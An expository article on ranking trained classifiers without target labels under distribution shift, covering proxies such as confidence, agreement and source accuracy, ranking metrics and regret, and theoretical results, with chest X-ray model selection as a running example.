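# Label-free proxies for ranking models under distribution shift

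## Choosing between trained models when the target data have no labels

Model selection means choosing which of several trained models to use. Normally a team runs every candidate on examples with known answers and keeps the most accurate. In label-free model selection, the team has inputs from the setting where it will use the model, but no labels, meaning the correct outputs for those inputs. It therefore ranks the candidates by a proxy, a number that it can compute without labels and that it hopes will rise and fall with accuracy.

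A hospital that wants a program to flag pneumonia on chest X-rays can download several public models, all trained on other hospitals' scans. Its own archive holds thousands of X-rays but no machine-readable diagnoses to check predictions against, so it has to choose a model without labels. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante, 2026) studies almost exactly this case. It uses six public models, labelled X-rays from three American collections and, as the new site, a Spanish collection called PadChest. None of the models had PadChest in its pre-training data.

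Radiologists could label a test set, but their time is expensive. Tushar and Rubin (2026), in *Synthetic CT as a First Safeguard for Choosing Medical VLMs*, add that labeling CT scans is slow and that privacy rules often restrict it. They instead ranked five public models on computer-generated scans, which come with correct answers, and compared that ranking with the one on real scans. For detecting a lung nodule and judging its size, the two rankings were nearly identical, with a rank correlation of 0.98 (1 means identical rankings, -1 reversed ones). For naming the lobe that holds the nodule, the correlation was 0.80, and the model that ranked first on computer-generated scans was never the best on real ones.

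The labelled X-rays from elsewhere are the source data. They may come from one domain, such as a single hospital, or from several. The candidate models were trained and passed validation on these X-rays. The hospital's own scans, which have no labels, are the target data.

### How target data differ from source data

A distribution shift is any difference between the distributions of the source and target data. A proxy can rank models well under one form of shift and poorly under another. In what follows, x denotes an input, such as a scan, and y denotes its label.

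Under covariate shift, the input distribution p(x) changes while the relation p(y|x) between input and label stays the same. For example, the target hospital may use a different scanner or serve older patients. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) counts changes in image acquisition and in patient subpopulation as covariate shift, since both alter how the images look.

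Label shift, which medical authors also call prevalence shift, is a change in how common each class is, p(y), while each class looks the same as before. The best classifier may still change. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a pandemic, when the same symptoms are more likely than before to mean that a patient has the disease. Its example of concept shift, a change in the relation between x and y itself, is a patchy haze on a chest X-ray that doctors might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) also lists conditional shift, a change in the appearance of a class, p(x|y).

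A move to a new hospital can bring several kinds of shift at once. The hospital can tell from unlabelled scans that its images are darker than the source images, but not that its doctors use a diagnosis differently. Every proxy therefore depends on some assumption about p(y|x).

### Classifier outputs, candidate pools and proxies

For each input, a classifier with k classes computes k raw scores, called logits, z₁ to zₖ. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one. The probability of class j is exp(zⱼ) divided by the sum of exp(z₁) through exp(zₖ). With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12. The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

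*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) stacks these probabilities into a prediction matrix, with one row per target input and one column per class. Many proxies summarize this matrix. The average of the largest entry in each row is the model's average confidence. The column averages show its dispersity, or how evenly its predictions spread over the classes. A model that labels every scan "healthy" with probability 0.99 has very high confidence and almost no dispersity.

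The candidate pool is the set of models to choose from. They may differ in architecture, in training method or only in random seed, and some may be checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at different points in training. In *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Kaichao You, Ximei Wang and colleagues (2019) define the aim as finding the model in a finite set of candidates that has the lowest expected loss on the target distribution. Since that loss depends on the missing labels, the team computes a proxy for each candidate instead and chooses the one with the best score. Deng and colleagues distinguish this from the related task of estimating one fixed model's accuracy on each of many unlabelled test sets. The two tasks use many of the same formulas, but a formula that works for the second may not rank candidates well.

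Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, trained over 80,000 models for eleven transfers between medical image collections and applied 13 label-free selection rules to them. Even with the best rule for each transfer, which nobody could identify without target labels, the chosen model was on average 6.4 percentage points less accurate than the best model in the pool, a shortfall called the selection regret.

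Proxies also differ in the data and model access they require. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sorts evaluation methods by whether they need labelled target data, unlabelled target data or no target data. A team choosing a proxy also has to check what source data and access to the model it requires.

| Proxy family | Source data | Target inputs | Other models | Access beyond outputs |
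|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy (baseline) | labelled, held out | no | no | no |
| Confidence, dispersity | labelled for some versions | yes | no | no |
| Agreement | labelled for some versions | yes | at least one | no |
| Invariance penalty | labelled, two or more domains | no | no | often features or gradients |
| Sharpness | labelled training data | no | no | weights |
| Calibration | labelled, held out | no | no | no |
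| Dataset distance | inputs | yes | no | usually features |
| Consistency under augmentation | none | yes | no | no |

These requirements can determine the choice of proxy before quality is considered. A hospital that downloads a public model may not be allowed to see the scans it was trained on, which rules out every proxy that needs source data. Some models return only a text answer with no confidence score, as did four of the five that Tushar and Rubin compared. Agreement, the share of target inputs on which two models predict the same class, can still be computed for such models.

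Invariance penalties, sharpness and calibration on source data, like source accuracy, use no target data. Each therefore gives a pool of models the same ranking whether the chosen model will be used in a children's clinic or a cancer centre.

### Source accuracy as the baseline

Anyone with labelled source data can rank the candidate models by their accuracy on a held-out part of it. This takes almost no effort, so a proxy is worth using only if it ranks the models better.

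Source performance is a strong baseline for ranking models. In the X-ray study, Larrea and colleagues ranked the six models by their area under the ROC curve on source data, which measures how well a model separates sick from healthy, and got rank correlations with target performance between 0.83 and 1.00. Their proxy sorts the target scans into bins by predicted probability. For each bin, they train one small classifier with every scan in it labelled healthy and another with every scan labelled sick, adding labelled source scans of the opposite class each time. If one classifier does much better than the other on held-out source data, the bin probably holds mostly one class. When the candidates had a small trained head on top, this proxy reached a rank correlation of 0.943 from all three sources. With six models, swapping one pair of neighbours in a perfect ranking gives 0.943, so the difference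 from the baseline is only a place or two.

The proxy gained an advantage over source performance when labels were few. With 100 held-out scans from one of the sources, the average correlation was 0.91 for the proxy and 0.75 for source performance, which is noisy when measured on so few scans. The comparison is weakened because Larrea and colleagues removed scans from the target set until its share of pneumonia cases matched the source, which requires target labels. They describe this as an experimental control, not part of the method, but a hospital without diagnoses could not do the same.

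Source accuracy ranks models well because much of what makes one model stronger than another, such as more training data or longer training, helps on both distributions. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and found that, after rescaling both axes, source and target accuracy often lay almost on a straight line. Changing the training time or data moved models along this line. But on tissue slides from a new hospital, models with 95% source accuracy had target accuracies from about 50% (chance) to 95%.

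Models with equal source accuracy can perform differently on the target data because the source data do not determine which solution a model learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Several rules may fit the source data equally well, and some rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the source data but not reliably elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in random seed. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test images and 2.4 on heavily pixelated ones. Ten retinal-scan models that also differed only in seed varied more on a camera type missing from their training data than on the standard test set.

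Source and target accuracy can be positively correlated over a whole target set but negatively correlated on a subset containing most of its images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, measured a correlation of 0.86 between the two across 1,800 chest X-ray models. They then searched the target set for images on which the relation reversed, and found a subset of 55,000, 77% of the set, with a correlation of -0.60. Because they deliberately searched for a reversal, using target labels, the result doesn't estimate what a typical hospital would encounter. But they checked it on models not used in the search, and a hospital whose patients resembled that subset would choose poorly if it picked the model with the best source accuracy.

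### How the selection rule became a research question

Papers on distribution shift long treated the choice among trained models as an experimental detail. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) criticised this practice in domain generalisation, where researchers train a model on several source domains and test it on a new one from which it has had no data, not even inputs. They found that some papers chose their settings by rules of thumb nobody had studied, while others did not say how they chose and so may have used the test labels. Readers could then credit a new algorithm for gains that came from careful tuning.

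Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that selecting a model is itself a learning problem, at least as hard as fitting one, and so needs an assumption about how the target relates to the source. They therefore considered an algorithm incomplete without a selection rule. Their software testbed, DomainBed, included three rules. The first scores models on held-out data pooled from all source domains, which makes sense if the target resembles them. The second leaves out each source domain in turn and averages the accuracy on the omitted domains, assuming that source and target domains are drawn from one wider population of domains. The third, which they called an oracle, uses target labels. They allowed it 20 evaluations per algorithm and did not accept it as a valid way to compare algorithms.

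A team with unlabelled target inputs can use importance-weighted cross-validation, a rule that Sugiyama and colleagues proposed in 2007. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) repeats the point about incomplete algorithms and describes this rule. The team multiplies the loss on each labelled source example by w(x), the density of such inputs in the target divided by their density in the source, so source scans that look like the hospital's own count for more. Under covariate shift, the weighted average estimates target error with a bias that vanishes as the data grow. This guarantee does not hold under concept shift, and in every case the team has to estimate w(x) from samples.

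### What different kinds of evidence can show

*STAMP* (2026) introduces a score that needs no target data and proves that higher scores go with higher target accuracy under five assumptions. Concept shift violates the first assumption, so the guarantee no longer holds. Another assumption includes a condition on the order of the models' margins that must be checked by measurement, so even without concept shift, the full ranking of models remains an empirical question. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) derived a lower bound on the target error of a linear classifier when the labels are noisy and the inputs contain irrelevant features. Under these conditions, higher source accuracy can go with lower target accuracy.

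Most of the evidence on proxies comes from computing a proxy for a pool of models, then using the target labels to check how well its ranking correlates with the ranking by actual performance. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *ODP-Bench* for ten methods, with 1,444 models and 29 test sets. A high correlation may arise only because better-trained models tend to be both more confident and more accurate. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) addresses a similar problem in language models by removing the part of each score that source performance predicts. The remaining correlations between pairs of test sets were positive for some models and negative for others.

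The result also depends on which models are in the pool. For one transfer between brain-scan collections, Xiong and colleagues found that source error ranked the checkpoints of a single training method fairly well, with a correlation of 0.57, but the correlation was -0.04 across all methods. Part of that drop may have occurred because the mixed pool included only the ten best-scoring checkpoints per method, which reduced the variation among them.

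Controlled experiments give stronger evidence about causes. D'Amour and colleagues varied only the random seed, so the differences they saw must come from the seed. Other researchers build datasets with a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in training, and deliberately break its link to the label in the target data. These datasets can show that a proxy misses a certain kind of failure, but not how common that failure is in hospitals.

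Testing a proxy under realistic shift requires a field trial, in which the proxy ranks models on data from a real new site and the labels are withheld until the ranking is fixed. All the forms of shift occur together, as they would for a hospital choosing a model, so the trial can't show which of them helped or hurt the proxy. Each trial also covers few sites. The X-ray study, for example, had one disease and one target collection.

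To test whether a proxy causes accuracy or only correlates with it, researchers train models to score well on the proxy and see whether accuracy also rises. Xiong and colleagues used two proxies both to train models and to select among them. MCC penalises confusion between classes, and BNM rewards confident and varied predictions. On the transfer between the first two brain-scan collections, when models were trained with MCC, selecting by MCC gave an accuracy of 76.2%, while the best model reached 89.9%. When BNM was used for both training and selection, the gap was smaller, at 84.6% against 89.8%. The accuracies of the selected models varied by seven or eight points between repetitions, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A hospital that picks the highest-scoring model from thousands of checkpoints is also optimising its proxy, even if it trains nothing.

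## Why a proxy can estimate accuracy well and still rank models badly

Researchers test label-free proxies both on estimating one model's accuracy on many test sets and on ranking many models on one test set. A hospital needs accuracy estimation if it already uses a pneumonia model and wants a warning if a new scanner lowers the model's accuracy, but it needs a ranking if it is still choosing a model.

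Earlier work mostly predicts absolute accuracy, although in practice people often need to know which option will do better, as Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) observe in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *What Does Softmax Probability Tell Us about Classifiers Ranking*, call ranking under-explored. They add that most estimation methods first train an accuracy predictor on several datasets, which is a lot of work to repeat for every candidate model.

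Evaluations of newer tools still tend to report estimation error. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that adjusts a model's confidence separately for each class until it matches the model's performance on labelled source data, then uses the adjusted confidence to estimate performance on target data. Across 6,572 test settings, the tool cut estimation error by 43% on real-world classification tasks and by more than half on segmentation tasks, in which a model outlines objects in an image. These figures don't measure how well the tool would choose between two models.

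### Measures of error, order and regret

Suppose the candidate pool has n models. Let Aᵢ be the target accuracy of model i and Sᵢ its proxy score. If the score is meant as an estimate of accuracy, the natural measure is the mean absolute error:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |Sᵢ − Aᵢ|

Spearman's rho uses only the order. If dᵢ is the difference between a model's rank by proxy and its rank by accuracy, and there are no ties, then

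ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Kendall's tau counts pairs of models. With C pairs in the right order and D in the wrong order,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

In both formulas, a swap at the bottom of the ranking counts as much as a swap at the top. Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues (2022), in *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?*, object that practitioners care mainly about the few best models, and they also use a top-weighted tau. In its common form, each pair of models has the weight 1/rᵢ + 1/rⱼ, where r is a model's true rank and the best model has rank 1:

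τ_w = (weight of pairs in the right order − weight of pairs in the wrong order) / total weight

If k is the model with the highest score, the selection regret is

regret = max Aᵢ − Aₖ

In the following example, three models have true accuracies of 70, 68 and 60, and three proxies score them.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | MAE | ρ | τ | τ_w | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 70 | 68 | 60 | | | | | |
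| Proxy A | 85 | 83 | 75 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Proxy B | 68 | 70 | 61 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 2 |
| Proxy C | 72 | 61 | 64 | 4.3 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0 |

Proxy A ranks the models perfectly but estimates their accuracy poorly. A hospital that expected 85% accuracy would get 70%. Proxy B's estimates are off by less than two points on average, but it picks the second-best model. Proxy C has the same rho and tau as proxy B, but its mistake is at the bottom of the ranking, so it still picks the best model.

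### Shared and model-specific bias

To see why proxy A succeeds, split each score into the true accuracy, a bias b that all models share, and an error eᵢ specific to the model: Sᵢ = Aᵢ + b + eᵢ. The difference between two scores is then

Sᵢ − Sⱼ = (Aᵢ − Aⱼ) + (eᵢ − eⱼ)

A bias b shared by every model cancels when two models are compared, so only the model-specific errors e can change the ranking. If model i is truly better than model j, the proxy puts it ahead exactly when eⱼ − eᵢ is smaller than the accuracy gap. Proxy A has a shared bias of 15 points but no model-specific errors, so it ranks the models correctly. Proxy B underrates Model 1 by two points and overrates Model 2 by two. This four-point difference is larger than Model 1's true lead of two points, so proxy B wrongly puts Model 2 ahead. A proxy doesn't have to be on the same scale as accuracy. Any strictly increasing function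 of accuracy ranks the models perfectly, as long as it is the same function for every model.

Accurate estimates limit regret if they are accurate for every model. If no score is wrong by more than ε, choosing the model with the highest score gives a regret of at most 2ε. This is because the chosen model's accuracy is at least its score minus ε, its score is at least as high as the best model's, and the best model's score is at least its accuracy minus ε. But if all the candidates' accuracies lie within four points of each other, an ε of two points only limits regret to four points, which even the worst candidate satisfies.

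A proxy can estimate accuracy well and still rank models badly if its bias differs between models. Suppose its score for model m on test set d includes a bias b(m) that depends only on the model and a bias c(d) that depends only on the test set. When we rank models on one test set, c(d) is the same for every model and cancels, but b(m) remains and can put the models in the wrong order. Correlating score and accuracy across test sets for one model at a time won't reveal this problem, because b(m) is then constant and doesn't affect the correlation.

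Suppose one model's average confidence is always 15 points above its accuracy, and another's is always 5 points above. For each model, confidence tracks accuracy perfectly across any collection of test sets. But on a target where the first model is 65% accurate and the second is 70% accurate, their average confidences are 80% and 75%, so ranking by confidence puts the worse model first.

Model-specific errors can be large in practice. *LaF* (Hu, Guo et al., 2022) describes two models that identify animals in photographs. Their source accuracies were 75.74% and 76.60%, but on shifted data they scored 76.82% and 65.30%. Source accuracy underestimated the first model's target accuracy by about one point and overestimated the second's by about eleven, so picking the model with the higher source accuracy meant a regret of 11.5 points.

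Deng and colleagues tested the same twelve proxies on estimating accuracy and on ranking models. Average confidence explained 86% of the variance in accuracy across test sets but had a rank correlation of only 0.66 across models. The comparison is rough because the models, test sets and statistics differed between the two tasks. Some other proxies did well on both.

### How the candidate pool affects the score

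A rank correlation depends on the pool of models as well as the proxy. If a proxy's only mistake among n models is to swap two neighbours, rho is 1 − 12/(n(n² − 1)), which is 0.5 with three models, 0.8 with four, 0.94 with six and 0.99 with ten. Adding seven very weak models that proxy B orders correctly to the example above would raise its rho from 0.5 to 0.99, but proxy B would still pick the second-best model, with the same regret of two points.

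The X-ray study by Larrea and colleagues included a weak model of this kind among its six candidates. CLIP, a general-purpose model, came last in all three comparisons. The proxy ranked CLIP correctly but swapped two other models that performed almost equally well. Without CLIP, the same swap would have given a correlation of 0.90 instead of 0.943.

Pools that mix groups of models can also hide a proxy's failure to rank models within each group. Suppose a pool has 50 models with an old architecture and 50 with a new one, and every new model beats every old one. A proxy that can only tell new from old, and orders the models at random within each group, has an average rho of 0.75. It would not help a team that had already decided on the new architecture choose a model.

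Agostinelli and colleagues found a trivial proxy that scored well in this way. They studied transferability metrics, which use labelled target data to predict how well a pre-trained model will perform after further training. In one experiment, they kept the model fixed and ranked 100 subsets of a dataset by how accurate the model would become on each. Counting the classes in each subset gave an average top-weighted tau of 0.87, close to the 0.90 of the best transferability metric. When they gave all subsets the same number of classes, the count could no longer rank them, and the best metric fell to 0.54.

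The trend in the whole pool can be the opposite of the trend within each group, which is called Simpson's paradox. *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (2021) reports it for two measures computed from a network's weights. Each had a consistent relation to test accuracy among networks of the same depth, but not in the whole pool. *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* (2022) reports that the paradox also appeared when the pool included models trained with unusually large learning rates. It addresses this by computing correlations while varying one training setting at a time.

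Mixing groups of models can also hide a relation that holds within each group. In Tu and colleagues' pool, models trained on images paired with text had a different relation between source and target accuracy from standard image classifiers, so a ranking by source accuracy would be biased for or against a whole family. The same may be true of Xiong and colleagues' brain-scan models, which source error ranked fairly well within one training method but not across all methods.

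*AgentSSL* (Lin, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a proxy's regret can depend on the pool of programs it ranks. The researchers had AI agents write programs that learn from a few labelled and many unlabelled images, without distribution shift. They collected 16,977 programs, including human-designed ones. On one dataset, three label-free scores had regrets of 0 and 3 points in the two settings tested. When the agents had used a different feedback signal to write the programs, the same scores had regrets of 15 and 39 points on that dataset. Some programs also used the same image features and differed only in what they did with them, so proxies computed from those features could not distinguish the programs, even when their accuracies were far apart.

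Rank correlation is usually low when the true accuracies are close together, because small estimation errors can then change the order. Rammouz and colleagues measured this for ranking domains instead of models, which involves the same arithmetic. They used a second model to predict which of a classifier's answers were wrong, and estimated accuracy from the number of predicted errors. With the language model Gemma-3-12B as the error predictor, the average rho was 0.64 across tweets from 15 American cities and -0.02 across 15 categories of Amazon reviews. The standard deviation of true accuracy was 2.8 points across the cities and 1.5 across the review categories.

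The tweets and reviews differ in other ways too, so Rammouz and colleagues also widened the accuracy gaps by adding errors. Rho rose from about 0.2 to 0.8. Part of the rise came from a version that added errors only where the second model already predicted them, which makes the ranking easier by construction.

In their study, too, the most accurate predictor of individual errors was not the best ranker. On the tweets, GPT-4o-mini predicted errors best, with 82.5% accuracy, but its average rho of 0.53 was below Gemma's 0.64 and LLaMa-3.1-8B's 0.63. On the reviews, a simple linear model predicted errors best, but LLaMa was the best ranker. This is not quite a direct comparison of accurate estimation and accurate ranking, because accuracy on single answers is not the same as the error of the overall estimate.

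### Sampling error in small pools and small target sets

With few models, a high rho can easily be luck. Three models have six possible orders, and three of those give a rho of 0.5 or more, so a random ranking would do at least as well as proxy B half the time. With six models, a random ranking has a 1 in 120 chance of reaching 0.943. Larrea and colleagues' three results of 0.943 came from the same six models and the same target hospital, so they are not independent. Rho is also sensitive to small changes when there are few models. When the models had no trained head, changing the number of probability bins from five to ten lowered the correlation for one source from 0.886 to 0.714.

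Uncertainty in rho shrinks slowly as the number of models grows. By a standard approximation, an observed rho of 0.7 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.10 to 0.93 with ten models, and from 0.52 to 0.82 with fifty. The approximation treats the models as independent draws, but checkpoints from one training run resemble each other, so fifty checkpoints provide less information than fifty separately trained models.

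Researchers check a proxy against accuracies measured on a finite number of labelled target examples, and those measurements are noisy. Suppose one model is truly two points better than another, and exactly one of the two is right on 20% of examples. The worse model will come out ahead about 7% of the time with 1,000 examples, and nearly 30% of the time with 100, so even a perfect proxy would appear to make mistakes. The proxy is usually an average over the target inputs, so it is also noisy when there are few of them.

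Rho can be high even when the order in the middle of the ranking is uncertain. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests how well AI models predict the effects of changes at companies, compared how 12 models ranked on a benchmark with how they ranked on real changes, and found a rho of 0.92. But the models in fourth to eighth place on the real changes had scores within 0.2 of each other, and the model that came second on the benchmark came fifth on the real changes. A test of whether the 12 models differed at all on the real changes gave p = 0.07, above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

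### Which measures studies report

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning face a similar choice, because they train policies (rules for choosing actions) on recorded data and must pick one before trying any of them. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports rank correlation, regret and absolute error, and notes that absolute error does not measure ranking directly. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which focuses on healthcare, leaves out squared error because the scores only have to correlate with true performance. *π2vec* (2023) uses absolute error to evaluate estimates of a policy's value, and correlation and regret to evaluate how well those estimates help choose between policies.

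Work on classifiers has adopted similar measures. *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) uses a weighted Spearman correlation. Tu and colleagues report Spearman's rho and the top-weighted tau, as do Deng and colleagues for their ranking task. Lin and colleagues measure regret, as does *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025), which studies how to choose a model by labeling a few examples.

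The choice of measure can change which ranking method wins. Agostinelli and colleagues built 715,000 experiments by varying the pool of models, the target dataset and the measure. When the task was to choose among model architectures, NLEEP was the best of five methods in 91% of the experiments scored by Kendall's tau, which measures how well a method orders the whole pool. In the experiments scored by the accuracy of the chosen model relative to the best one, NLEEP won only 30%, and another method, LogME, won 53%.

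Regret is the most relevant of these measures for a hospital that will install one model. If the hospital can label enough scans to compare a few finalists, it can use regret@k, the accuracy of the best model in the pool minus that of the best among the k highest-scoring candidates. Proxy B's regret@2 is zero. Regret also depends on the pool, since any choice among near-equal models gives low regret, so it needs a baseline such as random selection. In the three-model example, random selection has an average regret of four points, compared with two for proxy B.

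## What can be proved about accuracy from unlabelled data

No label-free proxy can rank models correctly under every possible shift. Two hospitals could hold identical archives of chest X-rays but record different diagnoses because one uses a stricter definition of pneumonia. A proxy would give each model the same score at both hospitals, since it depends only on the scans, the models and the source data, but the most accurate model might differ between them.

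Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) make this argument precise in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. They suppose that a team knows the whole source distribution and the whole distribution of target inputs, which is more than any finite dataset could provide. Even then, the team can work out the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if its assumptions about the shift leave exactly one possible p(y|x) in the target. If two versions of p(y|x) are possible, a classifier can be built whose error differs between them even though the team's data are the same. It predicts "healthy" wherever the first version makes pneumonia more likely than the second does, and "sick" wherever the first makes it less likely, so its error is higher under the first version.

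This result covers all possible classifiers. A team with a fixed set of models needs less information, because it only has to rank them.

### The inputs on which two models disagree

Let f and g be two classifiers that label scans as sick or healthy, and let D be the set of target scans on which their predictions differ. Outside D, the two models are both right or both wrong, so those scans cannot separate them. Inside D, exactly one of them is right. If P(D) is the share of target scans in D, and f is right on a share q of those scans, then

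acc(f) − acc(g) = P(D)q − P(D)(1 − q) = P(D)(2q − 1)

Suppose the models disagree on 10% of scans and f is right on 60% of these. Then f is more accurate by 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, or two percentage points. If q were 0.4, f would be two points worse. In an archive of 10,000 scans, the hospital can count the 1,000 disputed ones without a single diagnosis. It cannot tell from the scans whether f is right on 600 of them or 400. (With more than two classes, both models can be wrong on a disputed input, and the difference becomes P(D) times the gap between their accuracies on D.)

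Two models' accuracies cannot differ by more than P(D), the share of inputs on which they disagree, so P(D) limits the accuracy lost by choosing the wrong model. If the chosen model disagrees with each other candidate on at most 10% of target inputs, its selection regret is at most ten percentage points, whatever the true labels are.

The identity also implies that the disputed scans are the ones worth labelling. With q = 0.6, the majority of 100 randomly chosen disputed scans would favour f about 97% of the time. Radiologists sampling from the whole archive would have to read about 1,000 scans to find 100 disputed ones.

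### How the assumed type of shift can reverse the order

Without labels, a team has to get q from an assumption. Suppose half the patients in the source data have pneumonia, and a hazy patch appears on 90% of sick patients' scans and 30% of healthy patients' scans. Then 60% of source scans are hazy, and 75% of the hazy ones come from sick patients. At the target hospital, 36% of scans are hazy. Model f labels hazy scans sick and clear scans healthy, while model g labels every scan healthy, so they disagree on the hazy 36%.

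Under covariate shift, the probability of disease given haze is unchanged, so 75% of hazy target scans still come from sick patients. Under label shift, the haze rates are unchanged at 90% for sick patients and 30% for healthy ones. If 36% of target scans are hazy, then 10% of target patients are sick, because 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.36, and only 25% of hazy scans come from sick patients.

| | Covariate shift | Label shift |
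|---|---|---|
| q, the share of disputed scans on which f is right | 75% | 25% |
| Target accuracy of f | 83% | 72% |
| Target accuracy of g | 65% | 90% |

The source data and target scans are the same in both columns, yet f leads by 18 points in one and trails by 18 in the other. Garg and colleagues give a similar example with two overlapping bell curves. Their claim that the two assumptions imply different error rates for every classifier is slightly too strong. Their derivation contains a sign error, and the two error rates are equal if the source classes are equally common and the classifier's threshold lies midway between the curves.

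A team can estimate accuracy if it knows which type of shift it faces, but it cannot tell this from the scans alone. Under covariate shift, it can weight source examples as in importance-weighted cross-validation, if every kind of target input also occurs in the source. Under label shift, it first solves for the new class frequencies, as in the calculation above, and then weights each source example by the ratio of its class's new frequency to its old one. This works if no class's inputs look like a mixture of the other classes' inputs.

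### Confidence equals accuracy if the model is calibrated on the target

A model is calibrated on the target data if, among the target inputs to which it gives confidence c, a share c of its predictions is correct. Averaging over all confidence levels gives

accuracy = E[P(correct | c)] = E[c]

so the model's mean confidence equals its accuracy. Strictly, the identity requires only that overconfidence on some inputs offsets underconfidence on others.

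The assumption has to hold on the target, and calibration on the source does not guarantee it. Suppose model f's confidence exactly matches the source frequencies, which are 75% on hazy scans and 87.5% on clear ones. Its mean confidence at the target hospital is 83%, which equals its accuracy there under covariate shift but is 11 points above its accuracy under label shift.

For ranking, miscalibration does harm only if it differs between candidates, but without labels the team cannot check whether it does.

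### Agreement equals accuracy if the ensemble is calibrated

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of networks on the same data with different random seeds. They found that the share of unlabelled test inputs on which the two networks disagreed was close to their error rate. To explain this, they considered an ensemble of all the models that one training procedure could produce with different seeds. The ensemble's probability for a class is the share of these models that predict it.

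Consider the scans that a share p of the models labels sick. Two models drawn at random agree on such a scan with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

because either both say sick or both say healthy. If the ensemble is calibrated, a share p of these scans really does come from sick patients. A randomly drawn model is then right with probability p × p on the sick patients' scans plus (1 − p) × (1 − p) on the others, which is the same number. With p = 0.9, agreement and accuracy are both 0.82. The true label behaves statistically like one more model's prediction. Averaging over all values of p, expected agreement equals expected accuracy.

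The theorem is about the average accuracy of a training procedure, not the accuracy of one model. Two networks that differ only in seed have a single agreement rate between them, so that rate can't be used to tell which is better. A team could use the theorem to rank procedures, but it would have to train at least two networks with each, and each procedure's ensemble would have to be calibrated on the target data. A hospital that downloads six finished models cannot retrain them, so it cannot use the theorem to rank them.

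Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the calibration assumption already contains most of the result. An ensemble's agreement rate is the accuracy implied by its own probabilities, so assuming that those probabilities match the labels nearly amounts to assuming that the implied accuracy is the real one. Kirsch and Gal derive the theorem from this assumption in a few lines. They also point out that checking calibration on the target data requires target labels, which a team could use to measure accuracy directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this in the final version of their paper.

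Jiang and colleagues also prove that the gap between expected disagreement and expected error is at most the ensemble's calibration error. Kirsch and Gal tested how useful this bound is on 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They evaluated the networks on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, which adds pictures of the same classes from another source. Calibration error grew as they included inputs with more disagreement, and it was higher overall on CINIC-10, so the bound was weakest on shifted data and high-disagreement inputs, where a team would most need it. But the actual gap between disagreement and error levelled off, and error rose almost linearly with disagreement. Disagreement therefore predicted error better in this experiment than calibration can explain, so its value as a proxy has to be tested on pools of models.

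Noisy labels also break the equality between disagreement and error. In *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, Nikolaou (2026) shows that disagreement between independently trained models tracks excess risk, a model's error beyond that of the best possible classifier. If the inputs leave 15% of labels unpredictable, a nearly ideal training procedure produces models that almost always agree and are still wrong 15% of the time. The equality still holds exactly for the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the most similar training example, including any noise.

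Unpredictable labels do little harm to a ranking, because they add the same error to every candidate on a given target set. Mistakes that a training procedure makes consistently are more serious. Nikolaou proves that the entropy of a model's predictions over repeated training, a measure closely related to disagreement, ranks candidates correctly if they have no modal bias. This means that the prediction a procedure makes most often for an input is the best one available. A shortcut can violate this condition. For example, if every retrained model relies on the same misleading marker in a scan, the models will agree on wrong predictions.

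### Independent errors are enough to recover the order

Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, rank a pool of unrelated classifiers using only their predictions, whereas the methods so far compare a model with its own probabilities or with retrained copies of itself. They assume that the classifiers err independently given the true label. Among sick patients, for example, knowing that one model missed a case doesn't change the probability that another missed it, and the same holds for false alarms among healthy patients.

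Each model outputs +1 for sick and −1 for healthy. Let πᵢ be model i's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on sick patients and its accuracy on healthy ones. Going from healthy to sick patients raises the model's average output by 2(2πᵢ − 1). Under the independence assumption, two models' outputs vary together only because both respond to the true label. If a share r of patients is sick, their covariance is therefore

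Cov(i, j) = 4r(1 − r)(2πᵢ − 1)(2πⱼ − 1)

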